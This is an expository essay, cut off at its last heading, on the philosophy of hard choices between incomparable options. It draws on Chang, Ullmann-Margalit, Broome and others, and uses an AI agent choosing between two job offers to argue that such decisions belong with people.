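# Human commitment in hard choices as a reason to leave incomparable decisions to people

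## What makes two options incomparable, and what can an AI do about them?

In value theory, the study of what makes things good or better, two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Careers, places to live and medical treatments often seem incomparable because each has different kinds of merits. A choice between such options is a hard choice if it remains difficult once the chooser knows all the relevant facts. Philosophers have mostly discussed hard choices as a problem for one person deciding for herself. An AI agent, which acts for someone instead of only advising them, complicates the problem because either the agent or its principal (the person or body it acts for) could choose.

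Suppose Mara has two job offers and asks an AI agent to accept one of them for her. She cares about how far the work lets her practise her craft and about living close to her family. Out of ten, offer A scores 8 for craft and 4 for closeness, or (8, 4) for short. Offer B is (5, 8). If craft has weight *w* and closeness has the rest, 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- A: 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*
- B: 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

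A scores higher when *w* is above 4/7, about 0.57, and B scores higher when it is below that. Suppose that nothing about Mara or the jobs fixes *w* exactly, and that any weight on craft from 0.4 to 0.7 is permissible, meaning that a reasonable person with her concerns could adopt it without making a mistake. The table gives the totals for A, B and A+ at four permissible weights, where A+ is a version of A with a craft score of 8.2 instead of 8.

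| Weight on craft | A (8, 4) | A+ (8.2, 4) | B (5, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.60 | 5.68 | 6.80 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.10 | 6.50 |
| 0.6 | 6.40 | 6.52 | 6.20 |
| 0.7 | 6.80 | 6.94 | 5.90 |

The difficulty comes from the width of the range. If only weights from 0.6 to 0.7 were permissible, A would be the better job. A designer can hide the difficulty by fixing the weight at the midpoint, 0.55. The totals are then 6.2 for A and 6.35 for B, so the agent accepts B. Those totals don't show that a weight of 0.6, which is just as permissible, would have reversed the result.

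### The small-improvement test

A and B are not equally good, so the agent can't justify tossing a coin on that ground. The column for A+ shows this. A+ is better than A at every weight. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B, because whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. But A+ has a higher total than B only when the weight on craft is above about 0.556, compared with 0.571 for A. Over the rest of the permissible range, B still has the higher total.

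In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang, whose account of commitment lies behind much of what follows, sets out the small-improvement test as an argument with three premises. The premises are that A is neither better nor worse than B, that A+ is better than A, and that A+ is not better than B. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good. Chang traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who used something like it in 1954 to tell preference from indifference, and to Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 gave what she believes to be its first version as an argument. She also cites empirical work suggesting that people do make judgements that fit this pattern.

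The improvement has to bear on what matters in the choice, and it has to be small, because a large enough improvement can make incomparable options comparable. If A's closeness score rose from 4 to anything above 6, A would have the higher total at every permissible weight, and Mara would have an easy decision.

The test also explains why no single utility function can represent Mara's situation. A utility function gives each option one number, with higher numbers for better options, so if neither of two options is better, they must have the same number. Neither A nor B is better, and neither A+ nor B is better, so all three must have the same number. But A+ is better than A, so it must have a higher number than A. Mara's situation violates the assumption decision theorists call completeness, which is that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Andersson and Herlitz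 (2022) conclude more generally in *Value Incommensurability* that real numbers on a single scale cannot accurately represent values like these.

### A set of rankings in place of one

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, start from all the preference orderings a person may permissibly have. Each typically comes from one admissible way of weighing the criteria. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ordering, and two options are equally good if they tie in every one. If A ranks above B in some orderings and below it in others, neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation that scoring each option with a single number cannot represent. Mara's offers fit this model, with one ordering for each weight from 0.4 to 0.7.

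The model also allows for degrees of incomparability. If every weight in Mara's range counts equally, A ranks higher across 43 per cent of the range, and improving A to A+ raises that share to 48 per cent. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" when it ranks higher in nearly all permissible orderings.

An agent that treats "almost better" as good enough, or goes with the majority of weightings, can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, as the same model shows. Suppose there are four options and three permissible rankings, each running from best to worst: 3-2-1-4, 2-1-4-3 and 1-4-3-2. Option 2 ranks above 1 in two of the three rankings, as does 3 above 2, and 4 above 3. An agent that followed the majority at each step would therefore trade 1 for 2, 2 for 3, and 3 for 4. But 1 ranks above 4 in all three rankings, so the agent would end with a strictly worse option than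 the one it started with. Requiring a larger majority does not remove the problem. With 101 options, Hájek and Rabinowicz's recipe produces the same decline even though 99 per cent of the rankings favour each step. Mara has only two offers, so she doesn't face this problem, but an agent that makes many decisions for her may.

The scores in her example are more precise than anything in real life. Chang doubts that there is any unit in which intellectual satisfaction is worth 1.18 times as much as financial security, and the same doubt applies to craft and family. The example only needs several reasonable ways of weighing them that don't all lead to the same verdict.

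### Four explanations

Philosophers disagree about what explains that pattern, and their differing vocabulary makes the disagreement harder to follow. Here, two options are "incomparable" if neither is better and they are not equally good, whatever the explanation. Chang uses the word more narrowly, for pairs between which no comparative relation holds at all; this report calls such pairs "strictly incomparable". Andersson and Herlitz use "incommensurable" as the broad term, while for Chang it means only that two things lack a common unit of measurement, so one may still be plainly better.

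**Ignorance.** The first explanation is that one of the jobs is better, or they are exactly equal, and Mara cannot tell which. Andersson and Herlitz associate this view with Donald Regan. If it is right, tossing a coin would be guessing at a question that has an answer, which is acceptable when finding the answer takes more effort than it is worth and careless otherwise. The agent would also have no special reason to consult Mara, unless she knows something that it does not.

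Chang's main reply uses cases in which the chooser has authority over the answer. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, and still neither is tastier. If one dollop is too small to notice, the example can use two, with cinnamon. What matters is how the desserts taste to this person now, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. Chang also gives a weightier case, the choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. These cases seem to show that ignorance does not explain every hard choice. Whether it explains choices between careers is less clear, since nobody has that kind of authority over how a job will turn out, and Chang has to extend the point to such choices by analogy.

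**Vagueness.** In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, John Broome compares "better" with "redder". Some colours are definitely redder than a given reddish orange, some definitely are not, and those in between are borderline. Describing the borderline colours doesn't require a new colour relation. Broome treats a vague word as a package of precise meanings, its "sharpenings", and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Each weight from 0.4 to 0.7 would then be one sharpening of "better job for Mara". Hájek and Rabinowicz grant that a defender of vagueness can adopt their whole model this way. They differ from Broome in treating the rankings as preferences a person may have rather than as candidate meanings of one imprecise word.

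Chang thinks vagueness would make a coin toss acceptable, and counts this against the vagueness view. If it is vague whether a man is bald, one can stipulate that he is, and no further question remains. But stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design leaves open how the two careers compare. Broome draws a stricter conclusion from his own account. An option is permissible when the alternative is not better, so if it is indefinite whether the alternative is better, it is also indefinite whether choosing the option is permissible. In Mara's case, neither offer would be definitely permissible. Broome could also adopt a more relaxed rule, which Andersson and Herlitz credit to his earlier work. Under that rule, a choice is rational if the option is at least as good as every alternative on at least one sharpening, as both A and B are.

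The stricter conclusion makes the most difference over a series of choices. Suppose the agent turns down B in favour of A on Monday. On Tuesday, before Mara has signed anything, a slightly worse version of B arrives, with closeness at 7.8, and the agent switches to it. Mara now has a worse job than one she could have had on Monday. Monday's choice was a mistake for weights below 0.57 and Tuesday's was a mistake for weights above 0.56, so the agent went wrong at least once on every sharpening. Broome counts this result as a strength of his view. Chang, in her chapter of the same collection, disagrees. She holds that hard choices are exactly where rationality permits people to change direction in life, sometimes to their disadvantage. But her defence rests on a person determining the course of her own life, and it is not obvious that it extends to an agent that loses the better version of B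 through two coin tosses.

**Strict incomparability.** Joseph Raz's 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* made the small-improvement test central to the modern debate. Raz held that two options that pass the test stand in no comparative relation at all. He thought some relationships even depend on a refusal to compare, and that someone who would consider trading time with a spouse for money has misunderstood what a marriage is. He also held that a person may rationally take either of two incomparable options, and that what she wants can decide between them. If a pear and a banana are incomparable and she wants the pear, her wanting it makes taking it rational, although it was no reason to take the pear beforehand.

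Chang objects that wanting the pear is either relevant to the choice from the start or it is not. If it is, Raz counts it twice, once in finding the fruits incomparable and again in selecting the pear. If it is not, bringing it in replaces the original choice with a different one. She concludes that people facing strictly incomparable options can only "plump", which means selecting without guidance from reasons and so without exercising rational agency. It seems to follow that a coin toss would be no worse than any other way of selecting. Chang thinks this poorly describes how people choose careers and spouses, and treats that as evidence that those options are not strictly incomparable.

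**Parity.** Chang's own explanation is that the options can be on a par, which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She describes each relation by the difference in value between the two options. When one option is better, the difference is not zero and favours that option. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is not zero but favours neither. For example, the sorbet and the pie please in different ways, but the difference does not favour either. She thinks parity is likely when two things have very different qualities but are roughly similar in overall value. Parity is not transitive, so A may be on a par with B, and B with A+, even though A+ is better than A.

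Chang's "chaining argument", as Andersson and Herlitz report it, is meant to show that such options are comparable. It starts with a job that scores (3, 4), which is worse than B in both respects and therefore comparable with it. The job's craft score is then raised a tenth at a time until it reaches (8, 4), which is offer A. If one small change in one respect can never turn a comparable pair into a strictly incomparable one, then A is comparable with B. Luke Elson and others have disputed the argument. An obvious worry is that it resembles the paradox of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. A defender of vagueness would expect such a series to contain no sharp boundary.

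Chang holds that tossing a coin is fine between equally good options but would be irrational between two careers on a par. The proper response, in her view, is to commit, which means putting oneself behind an option or one of its features. By her account, this gives a person a new reason for it. She allows one alternative, drifting, which she also considers rational. A person drifts by intentionally taking a job because it is the easiest path or would please their parents, without standing behind any of that.

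### What the agent can do

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes three possible responses for an agent that has recognised Mara's offers as incomparable. It can select arbitrarily, for instance by using a random number or taking the first offer in the list. It can hand the decision to Mara. Or it can resolve the choice by changing its own priorities, for instance by narrowing the permissible weights to those between 0.6 and 0.7, so that A has the higher total at every weight in the range. Narrowing the range at random would be an indirect way of selecting arbitrarily, so a real resolution needs more than a random change in priorities.

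The case for handing over, as a matter of principle and not because Mara may have information that the agent lacks, runs as follows:

1. In a choice between incomparable options, a person can commit to one of them.
2. Such a commitment gives the choice a value that it would not otherwise have.
3. An AI's arbitrary selection does not give the choice that value.
4. So, other things being equal, an AI should leave the decision to the person.

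The first two premises fit most naturally with parity, but they may not depend on it. Broome, who rejects parity, is willing to suppose that Mara could make closeness to her family more valuable for her by committing to it, though he adds that the two jobs might still be incomparable. The third premise concerns only arbitrary selection, so the argument would need a separate answer for an AI that could resolve the choice itself. The first premise is only about what a person *can* do, so Mara may still toss a coin herself once she has the decision back.

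## What is the difference between picking and choosing?

A shopper who takes one can from a row of identical soup cans has no reason to take that can instead of the one beside it. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking and distinguished it from choosing in "Picking and Choosing", published in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1977). In their definition, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses among options when her selection is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". She picks when she is strictly indifferent and takes one anyway. An AI agent that accepts the first job offer in a list seems to treat the offers as interchangeable.

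Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, uses another example to give the conditions for picking. Someone offers a guest a bowl of candies that seem identical to the guest. The guest may take only one, and would rather have one than none. A guest who could take the whole bowl would have nothing to select, and a guest who disliked candy could decline. The candies don't have to be identical, as long as the guest has no preference among them.

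### Buridan's ass

The puzzle of Buridan's ass seems to show that nobody could pick. A hungry donkey stands midway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to go to one instead of the other. The puzzle is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher, although the donkey does not appear in his surviving works. In the eleventh century, al-Ghazali described a man who wants two equally good dates but can have only one, and thought it obvious that the man would take one. Leibniz disagreed, and Ullmann-Margalit quotes him as saying that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice must have some reason. Leibniz accepted that a perfectly balanced donkey would starve, but he thought no donkey could be perfectly balanced, because the universe is never exactly alike on both sides of it.

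Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser replied that people have completely symmetrical preferences all the time, and gave supermarket shelves as the standard example. Ullmann-Margalit thought picking was so common that life in a commercial society would be much harder if people tried to choose instead.

A shopper's picking would not become choosing even if, as Leibniz could answer, some difference too small to notice moved her hand. Perhaps she is right-handed, or the light falls on one can. She would still have no preference for the can she took, and wouldn't pay a penny to keep it if someone offered to swap it for the next one.

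She has a good reason to take a can, because she wants soup. She has no reason to take this can rather than that one, but she doesn't need such a reason to act sensibly. The same goes for the donkey, which is better off with either bale than with none. Tossing a coin doesn't avoid picking, since somebody has to pick which bale is heads.

The same defence covers cases in which the options differ. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, finds three sorts of case in the 1977 paper. In the first, the options are interchangeable, as the cans are. In the second, two doors look the same but only one has a treasure behind it. The outcome matters a great deal, but a person who can't tell the doors apart can rationally open one at random. In the third, someone booking a hotel could compare all the hotels in town and find reasons for choosing one, but may sensibly pick one to save the effort.

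If Mara finds her two job offers incomparable because of ignorance, she is like the person at the doors or the person booking a hotel. If one of the other explanations is right, more research would not settle her choice and the jobs are not interchangeable, so none of Ben-Menahem's three cases fits her.

### Picking at the bottom of choosing

Near the end of their paper, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggest that picking may underlie "the very core of our being what we are". Almost thirty years later, Ullmann-Margalit argued for something like this, and Ben-Menahem sets out her argument. Reasons always come from within some framework of values. A person can defend a choice by citing her values, but if someone asks why she has those values, she has nothing more to cite. She cannot, for example, decide to be moral for moral reasons, because those reasons would move her only if she were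 already moral. So people make their most fundamental choices freely and without reasons.

Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make big decisions without much reasoning, but not that they have to. In her view, the argument treats a person's values like the axioms of a logical system, which nobody can prove from within the system. Real values are less organised than that, and people are often wrong about which of their commitments are basic. They also revise basic commitments when they dislike where these lead, much as scientists give up a theory that keeps failing its tests. People who became disillusioned with communism, or with life on a kibbutz, usually began by questioning its results rather than its foundations.

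This seems right about how people come to reject values, but it less clearly explains how they settle on new ones. Several sets of values might survive the same criticism, just as several weights on craft are permissible for Mara, so some picking may remain, even if much less than Ullmann-Margalit thought. If even a little of what Mara cares about goes back to something she once picked, the case for handing decisions back to people can't rest on the idea that people, unlike machines, have reasons for even their most basic values.

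### Does Mara pick?

Picking, in the 1977 sense, requires indifference, and the small-improvement test shows that Mara is not indifferent between her offers. If the shop takes a penny off one of two identical cans, a shopper who was indifferent between them will take the cheaper one. But a slight improvement to A does not make Mara prefer it to B. She also has no preference that could determine what she takes, so strictly speaking she can neither pick nor choose.

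Ullmann-Margalit later used "picking" more broadly. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) contrast picking with deciding based on reasons. They say people pick when little is at stake, but also when the differences between the options are too large and confusing to think about, or are "in some respect incommensurable". One of their examples is a person who takes a job in Florida because the sun happens to be shining that day. In this broader sense, Mara can pick, and so can an agent acting for her.

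But Mara still differs from the shopper, who couldn't explain why she took that particular can. If Mara takes A, she can truthfully say that it lets her practise her craft better than B would. This reason supports A without making it the better job overall. She could therefore take A for a reason, as people do when they choose, even though her reasons taken together don't favour it. That looks like a third category between picking and choosing. A sceptic would say that she picked A and then described its good side, as she would have done with B. The two definitions don't rule this out, and even Mara may find it hard to tell whether that is what she did.

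Indifference also protects a shopper who picks repeatedly from ending up with something worse. Suppose she is indifferent between two brands of soup and has the first in her basket, and someone offers to swap it for a dented can of the second. She likes the first brand as much as an undented can of the second, which she prefers to the dented one, so she turns the offer down. Mara doesn't have this protection, so an agent that handles her offers like cans of soup could turn down B on Monday and end up with a worse version of it on Tuesday.

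Philosophers disagree about whether picking between such options is acceptable. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, objects that if hard choices were between strictly incomparable options, people facing them would be badly wrong to think they were still working out what to do, because there would be nothing left to work out. By contrast, *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* (2024) allows picking in hard choices and forbids only "plumping", which it treats as a different way of selecting arbitrarily. On this view, a choice is hard when a person has no overall reason to take one option over the other and the options are ultimate ends, things worth having for their own sake.

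The shopper also lacks a reason to prefer one option, and nobody objects when she picks. So the lack of such a reason can't be all that makes picking a career seem wrong. *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* adds, as part of the explanation, that the career options are ultimate ends. Yang (2025), in *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose*, notes that most explanations rely on the value relation between the options. Yang instead looks for a reason to choose that comes from the choice itself.

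Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that rational choice theory has no room for choices that are difficult in principle. If the aim is to maximise some value, the only difficulty is in the calculation. Once that is done, the person should take the option with the higher total, or can pick if the totals are equal. The agent that fixed Mara's weight on craft at the midpoint worked this way, and faced no further difficulty. For Ullmann-Margalit, difficult choices typically involve weighty consequences and a clash of values. She compares rational choice theory with an older approach by the psychologist Kurt Lewin, which treats such choices as conflicts. People cope with difficult choices, she says, by escaping, by reducing them to easier choices, or by adopting a strategy that spares them the decision.

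### Opting, converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit had a category of her own for some of the biggest personal decisions. In *Opting* she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Picking lies at the small end, although she adds that "small" refers to the balance of preferences and not to how much is at stake. At the other end is opting, which has four features:

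- The decision is likely to change the person's beliefs and values so much that she comes out of it a different person.
- She cannot go back, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows that she has a real choice between viable options, and that it will change her irrevocably.
- The option she rejects stays with her, and she may measure the success of her life against it.

Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry, and a gifted young person who could become either a concert pianist or a physicist.

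Someone who converts also knows that her life is about to change, but she feels she has no choice, and she comes to see her old life as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that the Apostles were converts in this sense. Someone who drifts knows that she is making decisions but not that they are big. She takes one small step after another and sees only in retrospect that they settled her career or her marriage. Ullmann-Margalit thinks Anna Karenina opts for her affair, while the heroine of Theodor Fontane's *Effi Briest* may only drift into hers.

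Chang means something else by "drifting". Her drifter lacks commitment but may know how much is at stake, whereas Ullmann-Margalit's does not realise how much she is deciding. If Mara thinks hard about both offers, sees that they lead to very different lives, and takes A because her parents would like it, she drifts in Chang's sense but not in Ullmann-Margalit's. If she instead takes a summer contract in a new town, extends it twice, buys a flat and realises fifteen years later that she has settled there, she has drifted in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, even if she was wholeheartedly committed to each extension.

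Opting raises a problem that the model with a range of weights leaves out, because that model takes Mara's concerns as given. Her concerns may depend on which job she takes. Suppose that a few years of A would lead her to give craft a weight of 0.7, while a few years of B would bring it down to 0.4. After taking A, she would score A at 6.8 and B at 5.9. After taking B, she would score B at 6.8 and A at 5.6. Either way she would think that she had decided well. If the jobs had the opposite effect on her, she would regret whichever she took. Ullmann-Margalit argues that someone who opts cannot know beforehand how her values will change, so she has no settled standard by which to decide. Much of the recent discussion of this problem follows the philosopher L. A. Paul, who calls such decisions transformative choices. Oxford University Press (2021) credits Ullmann-Margalit with identifying the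 problem before Paul.

Opting describes a kind of situation rather than a way of selecting an option, so it doesn't fill the gap between picking and choosing. A person in that situation still has to select somehow, and Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether anyone can do so reasonably. Opting and incomparability can also occur separately. Mara's choice may be hard without being a case of opting, because she could leave either job after a year. An opter's present values might clearly favour one option, even though she can't be sure she will keep them.

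Ullmann-Margalit recommends avoiding opting, where possible, by breaking the big step into smaller, reversible ones. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic with an offer from an unfamiliar country can ask to teach there for a term. An agent could similarly ask each employer to give Mara a trial week, without settling which job she takes. But people also drift through small steps. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, whom Ullmann-Margalit cites, observed that a series of small decisions can lock someone into a career without her ever definitely deciding on it.

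### When a machine does the picking

A person can have good reasons to pick. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit use the term "second-order decision" for a decision to adopt a strategy that avoids or simplifies ordinary decisions. Their strategies include picking, delegating, following rules and taking small steps. They assume that rational people try to minimise the total burden of making decisions and making errors. Rules take a lot of thought in advance and little later on. Delegating takes little thought in advance but leaves the work to someone else. Picking takes little thought at any stage. A shopper may therefore have a good reason to pick a can of soup instead of deliberating, even though she has no reason to take one particular can over another.

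Delegating and picking can also be combined. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that a delegate may "just pick". When the delegate is a chance device, such as a shuffled pack of cards, delegating becomes picking. An agent that uses a random number to decide between Mara's offers may have done a lot of useful work to find them and rule out worse ones, but a pack of cards could make the final decision just as well.

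A soup shopper seems to lose nothing by leaving that step to a machine. She gets a can as good as the one she would have taken, and saves a few seconds. Adding up decision costs and error costs gives the same answer even for Mara's job. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit count as an error any outcome that is less than optimal, by whatever standard applies. Neither of her offers is worse than the other, so neither would count as an error, and the agent spares her weeks of worry. If only these costs mattered, she should let the agent pick.

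But Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit don't think that it is all that matters. They allow that people may want to avoid responsibility even for a decision they would make well, which gives them another reason to delegate. They also note that people often think it important to take responsibility for a decision themselves, even when another strategy would give a better result. Delegating can also be wrong when it avoids a shared responsibility, as when one parent leaves a child's problem with alcohol entirely to the other. Mara's decision, though, is mainly about her own life, so she doesn't obviously wrong anyone by leaving it to an agent. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also say that a person who leaves a decision to "fate" loses the sense of responsibility that might have come with a considered judgement. That is a loss for some people, but others toss a coin because they don't want the responsibility.

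Even harmless picks can add up. Suppose Mara works freelance, and every week her agent accepts one of two equally good assignments for her. If it always takes the first in the list, and one industry's assignments usually come first, she may be a specialist in that industry after two years. She would have drifted there without making even the small decisions that Ullmann-Margalit's drifters make for themselves. No single pick would have been worth her attention, so an agent that consults her only about large decisions would never have asked. The agent would need to track where its picks were leading and tell her while she could still change direction.

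What Mara loses by letting the agent choose between the job offers depends on how she would have decided. If she would have tossed a coin, the agent can toss it for her, and she loses only whatever she values in doing it herself. She loses more only if she could have done something other than picking or finding the better job. Chang thinks she could have, by committing to one of the jobs.

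## Can a commitment create a reason that was not there before?

A reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. The fact that a stove is hot is a reason not to touch it. Some philosophers think this fact counts because burns are bad, whatever anyone wants. Others think it gives Mara a reason only because she wants to avoid burns. On both accounts the reason is there before she decides anything, since she can't make herself want something just by deciding to. Chang calls reasons of both sorts "given". She thinks people also have "will-based" reasons, which exist because someone has put her will behind something, and she calls her view hybrid voluntarism because it allows for both given and will-based reasons. If Chang is right, Mara can give herself a new reason for taking one of the jobs, instead of picking arbitrarily or continuing to look for the better one.

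### How a commitment works

Chang's *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009) describes someone who could become either a philosopher or a trapeze artist. She has investigated both careers, pictured herself in each and asked people whose judgement she respects. She is now certain enough for practical purposes that her reasons have "run out", meaning that they don't settle which career to take. Yet it seems reasonable for her to keep deliberating, and wrong for her to pick a career arbitrarily. If she were choosing between chicken pot pie and roast squab for dinner, and were just as certain that her reasons had run out, it would seem fine to pick arbitrarily and rather silly to deliberate further.

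Chang explains why people agonise over a career by dividing deliberation into two stages. People first weigh their given reasons. If those run out, they can go on to create a new one, and the agonising that seemed pointless is an attempt to decide which reason to create. For most people, the choice of dinner has too little to do with who they are for this to be worth doing, although it might be worth doing for a great chef. Chang rejects the explanation that the career simply matters more, because the importance of a decision doesn't change how the reasons for the two options compare and so can't explain what is left to deliberate about. Another possible explanation is that a person agonises because she can't bear to give up the life she won't have, as Ullmann-Margalit's opters might.

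According to Chang, a person wills some fact about an option to be a reason for taking it. The future trapeze artist might do this with the thrill of performing under the big top, or even with something that had no bearing on the choice before, such as her secret delight in wearing sequins. Chang rejects the simpler idea that a person adds weight to an option by willing the option itself. If someone has to betray a friend or cause a stranger pain, and her reasons have run out, willing the stranger's suffering may make that option worse instead of better.

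Someone who wills the thrill of the circus to be a reason for choosing it may seem to count the thrill twice, because it already counted in the circus's favour. Chang raises this objection to one reading of Raz, on which someone who wills to have the banana instead of the pear counts the banana's potassium a second time. Chang answers that, on her account, one fact can supply two reasons. An apple can exert a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on the same object, and these are two forces because they have different sources. Similarly, the thrill might give someone one reason because thrills are worth having and another because they have willed it to be a reason.

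Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, compares this act to naming a baby. When parents call their son Winston, calling him that is what makes it his name. They don't discover the name, or cause it the way striking a match causes a flame. A commitment involves more than stipulation, because the person also puts herself behind what she wills. Someone who commits to the speed of a new laptop takes the stand that a few extra seconds matter to her.

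She can do this only when her given reasons have run out, and by 2013 Chang thought this could happen in two ways. The reasons may favour neither option and yet not be equally strong, as with Mara's offers. Or they may favour one option, but by an indeterminate amount. Suppose someone can give her holiday bonus to Oxfam or spend it on a laptop, and her given reasons favour Oxfam by no exact amount. Committing to the laptop's speed can narrow the gap, but she still ought to give the money to Oxfam. If her given reasons had favoured neither, the same commitment might have made the laptop the option she had most reason to choose. Chang adds, without defending the point there, that a commitment can settle such a choice only if the options are on a par, so committing won't help Mara if her jobs are strictly incomparable.

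Even if A and B are on a par, a commitment may not settle the choice. At the permissible weight least favourable to A, A trails B by 1.2 points. If committing to her craft worked like extra points for A, it would have to add more than 1.2 points for A to come out ahead at every permissible weight. A weaker commitment would leave the choice hard, as the small improvement from A to A+ does. For the same reason, a commitment to living near her family would have to add more than 0.9 points to B. Chang would not put this in points. She says the outcome depends on how the new reason relates to the given ones, and she leaves the details open.

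Chang needs a further rule, because enough points would lift a clearly worse job above a better one, and she doesn't want anyone to be able to do that by willing it. So she holds that will-based reasons can change how strongly the given reasons favour an option, but can never reverse or cancel their verdict. She says people's power to change what they have reason to do has limits, just as they can't change the fact that there is a wall in front of them. The comparison makes the rule seem natural, but it doesn't explain why a genuine reason that someone has created could never outweigh another.

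A person's commitments together help shape what Chang calls her "rational identity", the reasons that determine what she has most reason to do across all the choices she faces or might face. This is different from her self-image and personality. A habitual liar usually has most reason to tell the truth, so his reasons for lying are not part of his rational identity. Chang imagines two people who start with the same given reasons. One commits to spotting rare steam trains and the other to finding rare stamps, and from then on they have most reason to spend their free time differently. She gives a similar example of two equally poor parents who could each keep an only child or give the child up to a loving, wealthy family. One commits to what the child means to her, and the other to the life the child would have.

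Picking can also affect what someone has most reason to do later. If Mara picks A on Monday, she arguably has most reason on Tuesday to refuse the slightly worse version of B. Chang answers that this new reason comes from the equivalent of a coin flip, so Mara has not shaped who she is by acquiring it. The same applies to her freelance work, where her agent took the first assignment on the list every week. She ended up with a specialist's reasons, such as a reputation worth protecting, without committing to the specialism.

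### Promising, deciding and drifting

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, distinguishes commitments from promises, which people often call commitments too. She illustrates the difference with the plot of a romantic film. Jack, a carefree bachelor, falls for Jill, who won't commit to him until he commits to her. He could sincerely promise to love and cherish her, just as he might promise to collect her dry cleaning, but she wants him to resolve, on his own, that she is "the one". A person can commit without anyone else's involvement, for example to Brad Pitt while alone in her living room, but a promise needs somebody to receive it. Promises also bind people who don't stand behind them. If Mara has promised her mother to take the job near home, she has a reason to take it even if she feels nothing for the place.

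Commitments also differ from resolute choice, the decision theorists' term for sticking to a plan because one has adopted it. In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that a commitment need not depend on anything the person did before and does not bind her afterwards. Someone can commit to building a life with George even if he has only been a casual fling.

A person can commit without consciously deciding to. She might live with Harry for a few years and find that her plans increasingly involve him and that she would give him a kidney if he needed one. She can even be wrong about what she has committed to. Chang's example is Jane, who is choosing between painting and banking. Jane thinks of herself as a free spirit and believes she should paint, but she has actually committed to financial security. According to Chang, she therefore has most reason to become a banker. This is awkward for an agent that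 hands the decision back to her, because Jane would tell it to accept the place at art school.

Drifting can look just like committing from the outside. One person might go to law school because she comes from a long line of lawyers, and another because she has committed to the law. Chang considers drifting rational, since the drifter doesn't act against her given reasons. The drifter also helps to form her own rational identity, if only by not adding a reason she could have created.

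### Two arguments for will-based reasons

Chang begins one of her arguments by asking what makes a fact a reason, or what "grounds" it. She thinks each of the usual answers fails as an account of every reason. If facts independent of people ground them all, then Jane might simply have most reason to be a banker, and nobody could tell her why. "That's just how things are" seems an acceptable answer when someone asks why a drowning stranger matters more than a pair of shoes, but much less acceptable in a choice about which reasonable people disagree. If desires ground all reasons, then a person with sufficiently strange desires could have a reason to want agony for its own sake, as Derek Parfit objected. And if the will grounds them all, a Mafioso could will himself a sufficient reason to shoot his rival in the kneecaps, as Gerald Cohen objected to Christine Korsgaard's version of the view.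 Hybrid voluntarism avoids these results. The Mafioso's given reasons settle that he shouldn't shoot, and Jane has most reason to be a banker because she has committed to financial security.

In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, her 2022 annual lecture to the Society for Applied Philosophy, Chang adds that defenders of independent facts and defenders of desires have argued for centuries without either side winning. She suspects that both are wrong to assume that all reasons are given. But long disputes can have many causes, and Chang offers this one only as grounds for keeping an open mind.

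Chang's point about Jane assumes that Jane has most reason to choose one of the careers. If Jane's given reasons have run out, a critic can say that she doesn't have most reason to choose either, and that reasonable people disagree because both are permissible. A will-based reason would then have nothing to explain. Chang says that she is showing how her view avoids familiar problems, and leaves the case for its truth to other papers.

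The argument from love is more direct. Suppose Harry is $50 short for a Broadway ticket. If he is the barista who makes a woman's coffee every morning, she may have a reason to tip him well and ask about his pet, but not to buy his ticket or give him a kidney. If she has committed to him as her partner, she may have a reason to do both. Chang infers that the commitment explains the extra reasons. She argues that it can't be a belief that Harry is wonderful, because anyone with the same evidence should share that belief, and not everyone is committed to him. Chang also rejects desires, emotions, intentions, plans and policies. She concludes that to commit to Harry is to will that his needs be reasons for oneself. On her account, this willing makes them reasons, and does not merely activate reasons that already existed.

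One doubt is that relationships seem to produce special reasons without any commitment. A father who never committed to his son still seems to have a special reason to give him a kidney, and perhaps years of living with Harry also create special reasons. Chang's strongest case is an on-and-off relationship in which a woman could reasonably commit or not. If she resolves one evening that Harry is the one, their shared history is the same the next morning, yet she seems to have reasons that she lacked the day before. Mara's case is a purer test. She has no history with either employer, so any new reason to take A that she gains by committing to her craft must come from the commitment alone.

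Chang also mentions evidence from psychology and neuroscience. Brain studies by Nakao and colleagues suggest that people use different processes when they follow external reasons than when they are guided by something internal. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky proposed in 1993 that people facing hard choices often "construct" reasons to resolve the conflict. Both fit her view, but they would fit equally well if people made up reasons to feel better about picking.

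### Bootstrapping

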